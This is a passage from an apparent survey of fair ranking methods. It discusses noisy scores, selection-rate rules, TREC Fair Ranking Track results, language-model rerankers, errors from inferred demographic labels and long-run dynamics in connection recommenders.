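A ranker's scores can also be right for a group on average but imprecise for its individual members, perhaps because there is data on few of them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models each score as true quality plus random noise. True quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, but one group's scores have more noise.

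If the employer selects fewer than half of the candidates by score, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places. Its scores are more spread out, so more of its members score very high by chance. If the employer selects more than half, that group gets less than its share, because more of its members also score very low by chance.

The main theorem is that equal selection rates always give better quality than picking the highest scores, except when the employer selects exactly half the candidates, where the two coincide. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, gives lower quality than equal rates, but never lower than no rule.

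An employer who knew the noise levels could do better still by moving each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. The table applies the model to an employer selecting 10% of candidates. The noisier group makes up 40% of the pool, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in that group and 0.2 in the other, compared with 1 for true quality. These extreme values come from the illustrations by Emelianov and colleagues.

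| Selection method | Places going to the noisier group | Average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 93% | 0.57 |
| Equal selection rates | 40% | 1.25 |
| Scores corrected for noise | 0.5% | 1.47 |

Equal rates more than double the gain in quality, but they take places from the group the employer knows least about. If that group is the protected one, the theorem does not justify raising its share above proportional, and correcting for noise would nearly exclude it. A protected group benefits when its scores are the more precise ones. Emelianov and colleagues leave open what happens when a group's scores are both noisier and too low.

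The result is weaker if the employer uses the noisy scores only to draw up a shortlist, then learns each shortlisted candidate's true quality through interviews and hires the best. Shortlisting the groups at equal rates still helps if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes more than half the pool. For shortlists between those lengths it can hurt, though by no more than 2% in the numerical examples. It can also leave the groups' final hiring rates further apart than selection by score would.

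### When the groups really differ

These results, except for the theorem that some table of minimums always works, assume that the groups have the same distribution of true quality. Under that assumption, a proportional rule moves the list towards the one that accurate scores would have produced. The recorded scores cannot confirm the assumption, because the men's small lead among the six applicants could reflect either merit or bias.

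Two of the papers test the assumption on the scores of 384,977 people who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and men's scores were more spread out. Emelianov and colleagues treated these scores as true quality and added artificial noise. When the noise was much greater for women, equal selection rates raised the quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both groups and few places were available, equal selection rates lowered quality by around 2%, because more men had very high scores.

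Celis and colleagues accept that if exam scores measure potential correctly, any scheme that admits more women lowers the average potential of those admitted. They then suppose that the exam underrates women, and scale up the women's scores until both groups have the same mean. Under this assumption, a minimum share for women raised the average potential of those admitted only if it was set between 11% and 19.4%, and raised it most at 15%. Women were about a quarter of the candidates, so a proportional minimum would have been above this range. Even after the correction, women's scores were less spread out, and fewer of them reached the top. Bias in the average score is therefore not enough to justify a proportional target when only the top few per cent are admitted.

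Candidates may also change their behaviour in response to the rule. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), candidates choose how much effort to make, and effort is harder for one group. Equal selection rates reduce competition between the groups but make competition within each group fairer. They can raise average quality when the share selected is larger than the advantaged group's share of the pool, and can lower it otherwise. Most hiring is selective enough to fall into the second case.

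### What relevance scores need to get right

The theorems on bias need less from a score than some fairness goals do. Minimum counts rely only on the order within each group, while merit-proportional exposure treats a score of 0.8 as deserving exactly twice the exposure of 0.4. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega list five criteria that scores should meet before an operator uses them to allocate exposure:

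- Credibility: candidates with more true merit get higher scores.
- Consistency: scores settle down as the ranker sees more data.
- Stability: training the ranker again gives similar scores.
- Comparability: the ratio between two scores matches the ratio between the candidates' true merits.
- Availability: every candidate has an unbiased score.

They trained a ranker on simulated clicks, corrected for position bias, using two artificial datasets and a collection of Wikimedia articles. The scores met the first three criteria on all three datasets and failed the last two. The correlations between true and estimated relevance were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, below their minimum of 0.3 for comparability. The ranker gave every item a score, but the scores were distributed differently from the true relevances.

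The ranker's scores were comparable at group level. For the Wikimedia articles, the true ratio between the two groups' average relevances was 1.04, and the ratio calculated from the ranker's scores was 1.02. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in a group average, so these scores are a safer basis for dividing exposure between groups than between individuals, which is how the method of Biega and colleagues divides it.

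However, the simulated users clicked based only on position and relevance, and the artificial datasets were designed to give both groups the same average relevance. The experiment therefore did not test the most important error here, users undervaluing one group. Balagopalan and colleagues also point out that the pass marks are a choice.

### Why the same rule costs more in some systems

Even with accurate scores, the same fairness rule can reduce ranking accuracy much more on one service than on another. *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares such a rule to a sales tax. When a government taxes sellers, they pass part of the tax on to buyers through higher prices. Similarly, when a service imposes fairness on groups of items, its users bear part of the burden by seeing less relevant results.

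In economics, the share of a tax that sellers pass on to buyers depends on elasticity, the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1%. Buyers pay most of a tax on bread because they keep buying it when its price rises, while sellers absorb more of a tax on diamonds, which buyers can do without. Xu and colleagues define the elasticity between two groups of items as the change in one group's utility per unit of change in the other's, where a group's utility is the total of the ranker's scores for its items across all the lists shown. If elasticity is high, as with diamonds, moving some exposure from a well-exposed group to a poorer one helps the poorer group a lot and users lose little. If it is low, as with bread, the poorer group gains less and users bear most of the loss.

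They then show that many fairness measures are versions of one formula with a single parameter, t, which sets how strongly the measure favours poorer groups. If one group has three times the utility of another, the measure gives the next item from the poorer group three times the weight at t = 1 and nine times at t = 2. The share of the tax passed on to users is

γ = 1 − 1/(1 + k)

where k combines the elasticities between all pairs of groups.

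The analogy is helpful, but the mathematics does not fully support it. The elasticities in the formula depend only on t and on how much utility each group already has, and the proof assumes that a unit of utility counts equally towards accuracy whichever group it comes from. Two services with the same group totals would therefore have the same γ, even if the replacement items were nearly as good on one and useless on the other. The paper is also inconsistent about whether users lose a little or a lot from fairness when elasticity is high. Its re-ranking method, ElasticRank, kept NDCG at about 99% in tests, but NDCG was calculated using the ranker's own scores as the ground truth.

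Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, explain the loss in accuracy by how much users' tastes differ. Suppose a service recommends one of two items to each user, and each user values one item at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half the users prefer each item, giving everyone their favourite is also the fairest outcome for the items, so users lose nothing. If all users prefer the same item, the fairest outcome is to recommend each item half the time, and the average value to users falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%.

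They prove a general version for any number of items and two types of users with opposite preferences. The loss in accuracy from fairness is smallest when the two types are equally common and grows as one type outnumbers the other. In their prototype recommender for research preprints, fairness also reduced accuracy more among users with similar interests. By the same logic, a minimum share should reduce accuracy less on a job site where employers want different skills than on one where they all compete for the same few people.

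This result, too, depends on accurate estimates. Greenwood and colleagues prove that when a service is unsure what a user likes, a strict fairness rule for items can lead it to recommend the items that users in general like least, even if the service is trying to protect its worst-served user. In the preprint recommender, users with little data received poor recommendations, but the fairness rule did not make those recommendations worse on average.

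## Tests on datasets and search collections

Most published evidence on re-ranking comes from tests on existing datasets. A researcher takes a dataset that records each candidate's relevance and group, sorts the candidates by score, applies a fairness method to produce a second list, and compares the two lists by NDCG and a fairness measure. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat because they involve no users, but the results depend on the dataset's definition of relevance.

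### What counts as relevance

| Dataset | Who or what is ranked | What serves as relevance | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Defendants | Low predicted risk of reoffending | Race |
| German credit | Loan applicants | Creditworthiness | Age or sex |
| SAT, IIT entrance exam | Test takers | Exam score | Gender |
| MovieLens, Netflix | Films | Users' ratings | Genre, age or popularity of the film |
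| TREC Fair Ranking Track | Academic papers, Wikipedia articles | Search logs, assessors' judgements or editors' lists | Groups of authors; gender and region of an article's subject, among others |

Exam scores at least record how people performed, but the COMPAS test of FA\*IR used another algorithm's predictions as its measure of relevance, rather than whether people went on to reoffend. If such predictions underrate a group, a re-ranking that moves the list closer to the true order can appear to reduce accuracy.

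The measured losses in accuracy are usually small. For example, NDCG fell by about 1% with FA\*IR on COMPAS and 4% with the New York bonus points. Both tests treated the original scores as correct, so neither could have shown a gain in accuracy.

When relevance comes from a separate source, re-ranking can raise NDCG. In *Bias vs Bias Dawn of Justice*, Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal re-ranked film recommendations so that users of different ages, genders and occupations saw a more similar mix of genres. With one standard recommender on a small MovieLens dataset, evening out the mix across age groups raised NDCG from 0.037 to 0.049. However, this recommender was so inaccurate that it had plenty of room to improve, and the test concerned fairness between users rather than between the items ranked.

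Coarse relevance labels also make fairness seem to require little loss of accuracy. Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando give an example in *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking* with six documents, two of them from a protected group. The only relevant document belongs to that group. Any order that puts it first has an NDCG of 1, so a method can place the other protected document wherever fairness requires without lowering NDCG. Search collections often label documents only as relevant or not, which creates many such ties.

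Which method appears best can depend on the fairness measure. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using a family of inequality measures with an adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter shifts the emphasis from providers with very little exposure to those with a great deal. On three datasets, the order of the methods often reversed as the parameter changed. The assessment of the learned corrections for Amazon Beauty similarly depended on the measure.

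### Comparisons with in-processing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, argue that in-processing gives better trade-offs than post-processing. Training with a fairness goal can search for the most accurate model at each level of fairness, whereas post-processing has to start from a model trained without regard to fairness. They add that post-processing needs group labels when the system is in use, and these labels may be unavailable or sensitive.

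Their experiments do not test the first claim, because none of the methods compared uses post-processing. They trained a neural network to recommend films, with a penalty for unequal exposure in the top 50, 100 or 200. The paired groups were horror and other films, documentaries and other films, and films from before and after 1990. In one set of top-50 results, the penalty cut the exposure gap by 32%, from 0.0139 to 0.0095, while NDCG fell by less than 1%, from 0.577 to 0.572. Their method generally had the best trade-off, though for the top 200 one baseline did slightly better on both measures at the same penalty weight.

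Their definition of exposure also makes the results hard to compare with those of re-ranking. A film's exposure is its share of the total of the model's exponentiated scores, so it depends on the scores themselves and not just on their order. Each test list had 305 films, so if a model squeezed its scores close together without changing their order, every film's exposure would approach 1/305. The gap in the top 50 could then be at most about 0.0033, which is lower than their method achieved.

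The theoretical argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the best model that training could find, and Zhang and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the model. Singh and Joachims's linear program finds the most accurate fair lottery for a given set of relevance scores. Post-processing cannot improve those scores, however, whereas a model trained with a fairness goal might learn to recognise relevant members of a group that it would otherwise have overlooked.

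Marcuzzi and colleagues compare LambdaFair, also an in-processing method, with two others. On average, its accuracy was 6.7% higher and its fairness 0.4% lower than with existing fairness-oriented training methods. This result helps in choosing a training method, but it doesn't show whether to train for fairness or re-rank.

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian provide more direct evidence from tests on the COMPAS and German credit datasets, where building each list separately generally did at least as well as using a trained scoring model. The datasets were small, and the goal was balance within each list, which suits methods that use information about the whole list.

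The case for post-processing is stronger on practical grounds than on accuracy. Post-processing needs no retraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method took about two hours to train on a graphics processor, and two rival methods had not finished training after three days. A company that changed its fairness target would have to retrain such a model, but could change a re-ranking rule immediately.

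### Rankings recovered from pairwise comparisons

*Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) tests whether post-processing can bring a biased ranking closer to the true one. In the paper's example, experts on a recruitment platform see two CVs at a time and choose the stronger, and the platform builds a ranking from their choices. If the experts underrate one group, its members lose too many comparisons and are ranked too low.

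They simulated 400 people in two groups of equal size. Everyone's true skill came from the same normal distribution. Each member of the disadvantaged group also received a random penalty, and judges responded to this lower, perceived score. The probability that person i beats person j was

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

where s is the perceived score. The settings gave the more skilled person a 75% chance of winning on average, and gave a member of the advantaged group a 75% chance against a member of the other.

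In each of 500 rounds, the simulation selected a fifth of the people and paired them at random. It chose them in one of three ways: at random, with three quarters from the disadvantaged group, or with a preference for those who already ranked highly. Four methods then turned the results into a ranking:

- David's Score adds up each person's wins and losses, giving more weight to wins over successful opponents.
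- RankCentrality follows a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners and ranks people by how often it visits them.
- GNNRank uses a neural network to compare people's patterns of wins and losses.
- Fairness-Aware PageRank also uses a random walk, but divides the total weight equally between the groups.

The first three ignore group membership. Ahnert and colleagues re-ranked their output with FA\*IR or with EPIRA, which makes as few swaps as possible until the exposure gap is small enough. They measured error against true skill:

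error = √[ Σ (t_i − t_j)² over pairs in the wrong order / Σ (t_i − t_j)² over all pairs ]

where t is true skill, so reversing two people of very different ability counts for more than reversing two similar ones. They also calculated the error separately for pairs involving each group.

FA\*IR closed most of the exposure gap and greatly reduced the overall error. Applying FA\*IR to GNNRank's rankings gave the lowest error, ahead of Fairness-Aware PageRank, which put too many members of the disadvantaged group near the top. EPIRA also closed the exposure gap but did not reduce the error.

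FA\*IR could improve accuracy because the bias mainly affected how the two groups were interleaved, not the order within each. The minimum counts in the theorem by Celis and colleagues can improve accuracy for the same reason. The groups were equally skilled and equally large, so most long prefixes of the true ranking had roughly equal numbers from each, and FA\*IR moved the recovered ranking towards that pattern. EPIRA had less effect on the error, probably because exposure depends heavily on the top positions. A few swaps there can close the exposure gap while hundreds of pairs further down remain in the wrong order.

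FA\*IR worked best with a target above one half, even though the groups were equal in size. This is probably because it tolerates shortfalls, which a higher target offsets. With a target of one half and the corrected threshold for a list of 100, it accepts a list with only 40 people from the disadvantaged group.

The improvement differed between the groups. When people who already ranked highly were more likely to be compared again, the disadvantaged group took part in fewer comparisons, and the order of its members was less accurate. FA\*IR cannot correct errors within a group, so although GNNRank with FA\*IR had the lowest total error, it tended to widen the difference in accuracy between the groups. Fairness-Aware PageRank kept that difference small, so Ahnert and colleagues suggest it may still be preferable in this case.

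Ahnert and colleagues could not confirm the result for FA\*IR on real data. Their dataset contains 250,249 judgements by crowdworkers about which of two faces is older, and the workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. Because the women in the dataset really were younger on average, they kept only equal numbers of men and women of each age, leaving 4,806 images. The available FA\*IR software, which handles at most 400 candidates, crashed, and EPIRA had little effect.

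Fairness-Aware PageRank did run, but its ranking was less accurate than those from the methods that ignored gender. The bias in these judgements was weaker than in the simulation, with men winning about 63% of comparisons against women rather than 75%. A fixed correction that helps when bias is strong can therefore reduce accuracy when bias is weak. FA\*IR's gain in the simulation also depends on the groups being equally skilled, which the researchers built into the data.

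### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

Researchers who test their own method usually also choose the data and the measure. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets the same task for every team and scores the results centrally. Its fair ranking track began in 2019. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the track as a benchmark for comparing methods.

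The first two tracks concerned academic search. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams re-ranked abstracts using data from the search engine Semantic Scholar. The organisers did not reveal the author groups in advance, so a method had to work for groups it had not been designed for. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers kept the groups hidden until teams had submitted their results. They also added a second task, in which teams searched the collection themselves.

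The next two tracks used English Wikipedia. Volunteers organise their work in WikiProjects, each devoted to a topic, and an article that editors notice is more likely to be improved. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks. The first was to produce one list of 1,000 articles for a project's coordinator. The second was to produce 100 lists of 50 for individual editors, with articles that needed more work ranked higher. Teams knew that the lists had to be fair to different continents, but not that the organisers would also assess fairness by the gender of the people in biographies.

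The track's target shares are a compromise, because matching Wikipedia's existing articles would have rewarded systems for reproducing its gaps and equal shares would have ignored real differences in relevance. For gender, the target is halfway between the make-up of the relevant articles and equal shares, so if 80% of the relevant biographies are of men, the target for men is 65%.

Four teams took part in 2021. Three runs from the University of Glasgow illustrate the trade-off. Judging by their names, the first ranked articles by relevance alone and the other two were adjusted for fairness:

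| Run | NDCG | AWRF | Score (NDCG × AWRF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UoGTrRelT1 | 0.212 | 0.656 | 0.137 |
| UoGTrDivPropT1 | 0.216 | 0.711 | 0.153 |
| UoGTrDExpDisT1 | 0.207 | 0.830 | 0.176 |

The last run won, with a much higher AWRF than the first and an NDCG only 2% lower. The second run improved slightly on both measures. All three had low accuracy, and assessors judged only the first 20 articles of each submitted list, so the small differences in NDCG are uncertain.

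The results for 2022 look very different. The track added attributes such as occupation, popularity and the age of the article, and measured fairness over every combination of them, giving more than 11 million categories. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* lists 27 runs for the first task. A Glasgow run labelled relevance-only had the highest AWRF, 0.525. The overall winner had a lower AWRF, 0.499, but a much higher NDCG, 0.724 against the Glasgow run's 0.604.

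A list of 500 articles cannot come close to matching a target spread over millions of categories, so AWRF varied little, from 0.44 to 0.52, and NDCG largely determined which run won. Fairness methods could still help on a narrower target. Another Glasgow run, apparently re-ranked for exposure, had almost the same overall AWRF as the relevance-only run and an NDCG 1% lower. For gender alone, however, its combined score was higher, 0.545 against 0.527. Since its NDCG was slightly lower, the gain must have come from AWRF for gender, which rose from about 0.87 to 0.91.

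For the second task, the organisers compared each group's average exposure over 100 lists with its target. The resulting loss has two parts that depend on the ranking:

loss = disparity − 2 × alignment + constant

Disparity measures how concentrated exposure is, and alignment measures how well it matches the target. The best run used an algorithm that tracked exposure and relevance and chose lists from a pool by trial and error. Its loss was 1.12, about half the 2.22 of the same team's relevance-only run, but its alignment was lower, at 0.049 compared with 0.079. Across all runs, disparity ranged from 1.08 to 4.23 and alignment never exceeded 0.12, so a team could do well mainly by spreading exposure widely.

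The track's labels are also incomplete. Only 74% of people in Wikidata, the database behind many of the labels, have a recorded country of citizenship. WikiProjects had not tagged all the articles relevant to them, so some articles counted as irrelevant are probably relevant. The track calculated exposure from an assumed curve that gives the first two positions equal attention, not from observations of how editors read the lists.

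### Language-model rerankers

Search engines increasingly use language models to rerank the results of a first search. These models judge relevance better than older methods, and some write out their reasoning before deciding. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (March 2026) reports how six such rerankers performed on the 2022 TREC data. None were given instructions about fairness, so the experiment tested whether better relevance judgements alone make lists fairer.

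Each model reordered the top 500 articles from a first search. The table shows results for the first ten positions when that search used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula:

| Ranking | Reasoning | NDCG | AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | – | 0.540 | 0.336 |
| RankZephyr | No | 0.760 | 0.338 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.721 | 0.343 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.526 | 0.337 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.721 | 0.344 |
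| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.712 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.617 | 0.337 |

Most of the models greatly improved relevance, but none noticeably changed AWRF. Results were similar with other first searches. Even when the researchers started from an artificial list with nearly perfect relevance, AWRF stayed between 0.345 and 0.353. They conclude that reasoning neither helps nor harms fairness. They also note that the models learned only to judge relevance, and that an article's text often does not mention the attributes in question.

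The evidence for "no harm" is weaker than the statistical tests suggest. The tests counted two rankings as equivalent if their AWRF differed by less than 0.05, but the average AWRFs of all the rankings in the study are within about 0.02 of each other. Ten articles can cover even fewer of the millions of categories than 500 can, so AWRF would probably have been low and stable regardless of which model ranked the articles.

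The results for individual attributes are more informative. For the artificial list, the study reports the product of AWRF and NDCG for each attribute. Dividing by NDCG gives an approximate AWRF, and the same calculation reproduces the published overall values to within 0.003. By this estimate, AWRF for gender fell from 0.98 before reranking to 0.94 with Rank1, 0.93 with ReasonRank and RankZephyr, and 0.90 with MonoT5. It changed little with the two models that were worst at finding relevant articles. The choice of target may explain part of this pattern, because a list with the same make-up as the relevant articles does not match the target.

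With every model, fairness was lowest for geography, the region an article is about. Estimated AWRF for this attribute was 0.86 before reranking and 0.82 to 0.83 with the four most accurate models. Fairness differed less between reasoning and non-reasoning models than between gender and geography. An operator who wants a fairer list therefore needs a method that takes groups into account, not just a better reranker.

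### Limits set by the candidate set

A re-ranking method can only reorder the candidates it receives. Suppose a search returns 500 people, 25 of them women, and the operator wants women to hold half of the first 100 places. Re-ranking can put at most 25 women there. Placing all 25 near the top would give them plenty of exposure, but would not help qualified women whom the search missed.

A re-ranking method can change group exposure more when it has more candidates to choose from. For a query about types of sailboat, seven of BM25's first ten articles were about American boats. Rank1 chose from 500 articles, and its top ten also included boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal. It could not have produced that list from BM25's first ten alone. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* also notes that the quality and diversity of the candidates limit what post-processing can achieve.

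Many dataset tests avoid this problem by fixing the candidates in advance. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, gave each user a test list of five films the user had rated and 300 others, so relevant films were always available. In the TREC tasks that covered all of Wikipedia, teams had to find the articles themselves, and missing relevant ones lowered their scores. NDCG calculated only over the retrieved candidates does not account for such omissions, so a search that misses every qualified woman can still have an NDCG of 1 if it ranks the men correctly.

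## Simulations of wrong group labels and repeated use

In most of the dataset tests, each re-ranker had the correct group for every candidate and ran only once. A real service often has to guess people's groups, and it keeps ranking people whose prospects depend partly on earlier rankings. Researchers have studied both problems mainly through simulation.

### Why operators guess group labels

Many people never tell a website their race or gender. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, and those who answer may differ from the rest. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's data protection regulation also strictly limits the collection and use of demographic data. US rules largely stop consumer lenders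 from collecting it, while forbidding them to discriminate.

Operators therefore infer group labels, and some tools guess gender or race from a name or a photo. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with an address. It takes each racial group's share of the people with that surname, multiplies it by the fraction of the group's population living in the area, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A resident with that surname then has a two in three chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each group, which Osoba and colleagues say is probably untrue.

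LinkedIn uses these probabilities only to measure fairness and never assigns anyone a race. But a re-ranker that counts group members needs a label for each person, so the operator has to treat someone with a two in three chance of belonging to a group as a definite member.

### Inferred labels in a re-ranker

Two wrong labels are enough to undo the re-ranking of the six applicants. Suppose a tool mistakes the second man for a woman and the best woman for a man. With a target of one half, DetConstSort, one of LinkedIn's minimum-count methods, produces this list:

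| Position | Relevance | Inferred gender | True gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | Man | Man |
| 2 | 0.81 | Woman | Man |
| 3 | 0.80 | Man | Man |
| 4 | 0.78 | Woman | Woman |
| 5 | 0.79 | Man | Woman |
| 6 | 0.77 | Woman | Woman |

The inferred genders alternate perfectly, but the true order is still AAABBB, and the best woman has dropped a place. DCG remains 2.647, so the accuracy measure does not reveal the problem, and a fairness check that used the same labels would not reveal it either. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, address the measurement problem by estimating each group's share of a ranking with statistical methods designed for that purpose instead of counting predicted labels.

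In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested DetConstSort with labels from real inference tools. Three tools inferred race from names, one inferred gender from names, and one, DeepFace, inferred both from photos. On people whose groups were known, the tools tended to label minorities as white, and DeepFace tended to label women as men.

The researchers first ran simulations in which they varied the accuracy of the labels from 10% to 100%. They gave candidates random scores and used DetConstSort to build lists of 300 with target shares for three or four groups. As accuracy rose, representation moved closer to the targets and exposure became more equal. With inaccurate labels, some re-ranked lists were less fair than the lists sorted by score. NDCG did not drop significantly, but every group had the same distribution of scores, as in LinkedIn's own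 simulations.

The study then used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 startup founders by funding, and 1,115 equestrians by their sport's ratings. The reference labels were the gender people had stated for themselves and their race as judged by crowdworkers from photos. For the chess players, re-ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than re-ranking with the reference labels, and one combination of tools was less fair than no re-ranking. NDCG was unaffected. For the equestrians, the results with inferred labels were closer to those with the reference labels.

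Some groups that the re-ranking should have helped ended up worse off. In the chess ranking, one tool labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. Places reserved for Hispanic men could therefore go to others, and Hispanic men became less represented than before the re-ranking. Tools also labelled some highly rated men as women. These men counted towards the women's minimums, so women moved up less than they should have and received less attention than in the original ranking. Among the founders, all five people labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian.

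These reversals involve so few people that the same tool could harm a different group on another list. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not re-rank with inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate.

Small groups are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the pool and a tool mislabels 10% of members and 10% of outsiders. The group's label then goes to members who make up 4.5% of the pool and outsiders who make up 9.5%, so about two thirds of the people with the label are outsiders.

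### Inferring gender or ignoring it

Olulana and colleagues looked for the rate of gender-label errors at which an operator would do better to ignore gender. They used data on law students, basketball players, COMPAS defendants and Boston Marathon runners. Their baseline was ListNet, a standard method for training a ranker, without gender as an input. They compared it with two methods that used inferred gender. One applied DetConstSort to ListNet's output, and the other was DELTR, an in-processing method that penalises unequal exposure during training. They randomly flipped a share of the gender labels, ranging from none to all, then measured exposure using people's true gender.

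Until about 15–20% of the group labels were wrong, both fairness methods brought the groups' average exposures closer together than the baseline did. The paper's summary sets a more cautious limit, recommending that labels be inferred only if no more than about 10% are wrong.

Wrong labels generally harmed DELTR more than they harmed re-ranking. DELTR usually learned to raise the disadvantaged group's scores, so members with the wrong label missed this increase. On the marathon data, it had learned to lower that group's scores, so wrong labels helped. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) notes more generally that enforcing a fairness constraint on noisy labels does not guarantee fairness for the true groups.

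The re-ranker's stability is weak evidence that it tolerates wrong labels. DetConstSort took its target shares from the inferred labels, so flipping every label swapped the names of the two groups and produced the same list as perfect labels. Re-ranking also had little benefit for errors to reduce, as measured by NDKL, because the re-ranked lists scored about the same as the baseline at every error rate, except on the basketball data, where the baseline did better.

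The researchers also tried three commercial services that infer gender from names. When a service gave no answer, they assigned the person to the disadvantaged group. The final shares of wrong labels, calculated from their counts, were:

| Service | Basketball | COMPAS | Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Behind the Name | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| Namsor | 47% | 12% | 32% |

Namsor gave no answer for 60% of the basketball players and classified the rest correctly. The researchers counted the unclassified players as women, although most were men. Counting them all as men instead would have reduced the error rate to 13%, but 131 women would have lost their protection. An operator's rule for missing answers can therefore matter more than the tool's accuracy.

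The 10–20% threshold comes from simulations of random labeling errors that were equally common in two groups. It may not hold for race, where there are more groups and some are small, or for tools that consistently mistake one group for another.

### Re-ranking with probabilities

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, avoid rounding by using the probabilities themselves. Ten people who each have a 60% chance of being women count as six women, whereas labelling each person with their most likely gender would count ten. The operator caps each group's count in the first k places, for every k. The method then looks for the most accurate ranking that satisfies

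Σ P_i ≤ U × (1 + slack)

where the sum covers the people in the first k places, P_i is the probability that person i belongs to the group, and U is the cap.

The slack allows for chance variation and shrinks as k grows. If everyone has a 50% chance of being a woman, the first two people will have the same gender half the time, however they are ranked. The first 100 will usually include between 40 and 60 women.

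When the caps give groups equal shares, the main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no group exceeds roughly 1 + 1/√k times its cap, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ranking is also at least as accurate as any that meets a somewhat stricter version of this guarantee. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can achieve a much stronger fairness guarantee. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so they solve a linear program and round the result to a ranking, which weakens the guarantees slightly.

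The constants make the theorem uninformative for short lists. For two groups and a list of 25, the bound allows one group to take every place. The experiments used lists of this length with a much smaller slack, so they are better evidence of how the method performs in practice.

In a synthetic test, 40% of the people labelled as minority members belonged to the majority, while 10% of the majority labels were wrong. On a scale where 1 means perfectly balanced representation, the new method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the achievable accuracy. DetGreedy and two other re-rankers, which used each person's most likely group, scored at most 0.68 under strict fairness settings, worse than the 0.75 scored without re-ranking. On the chess data, with four groups defined by race and gender, the new method scored about 0.67 and those three re-rankers about 0.61. All of these methods beat the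 original order.

The theorem assumes that the operator knows the correct probabilities and that errors about different people are independent. The chess test violated the first assumption. Of the players with an estimated probability above 75% of being non-white men, only 31% were labelled as such in the reference data, but the method still did best. Correlated errors may be a more serious problem. If a tool assigns the wrong group to names from a whole community, the errors are all in the same direction and do not cancel out in a longer list.

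### Recommendations over many rounds

Even with correct labels, repeated fair lists may not keep groups equal. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with. It had 1,000 members, 65% of them in the majority group. Majority members started with about 34 connections on average, 30% more than minority members, who had about 26.

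Over 2,500 steps, members received lists of 20 suggestions. Those with larger networks received lists more often and were more likely to connect with the people suggested. Shared contacts and similar profiles also affected the chance of a connection. The researchers compared three policies:

- No fairness rule.
- Equal exposure within each list.
- Equal expected connections, which weights each person's exposure by the probability that the viewer would connect with them, then equalises the group averages.

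With no rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in connections grew from 30% to 60%. The equal-exposure rule reduced the majority's share to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership. Minority members gained 2.1 more connections on average than with no rule, but the gap in connections still grew. The rule equalizing expected connections raised that gain to 2.6, and the gap grew more slowly still.

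The gap persisted because both rules control who appears in a list but not who receives one. Each new connection enlarges the networks of both the viewer and the person suggested. Under equal expected connections, the majority made up 65.4% of the suggested people who gained a connection, but 68.7% of everyone who gained one. It must therefore have made up about 72% of the viewers who gained one. Majority members received more lists and connected with more of the people on them, which enlarged their networks and brought them still more lists.

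This explanation depends on how users are assumed to behave. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that people with very large networks might stop looking for connections, which would weaken the effect. They also do not model users who deliberately avoid one group, and they warn that extra exposure could backfire with such users. The simulation is also short for each member, since at the initial rates a typical member would receive only about four lists in 2,500 steps.

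### When a fixed rule is enough

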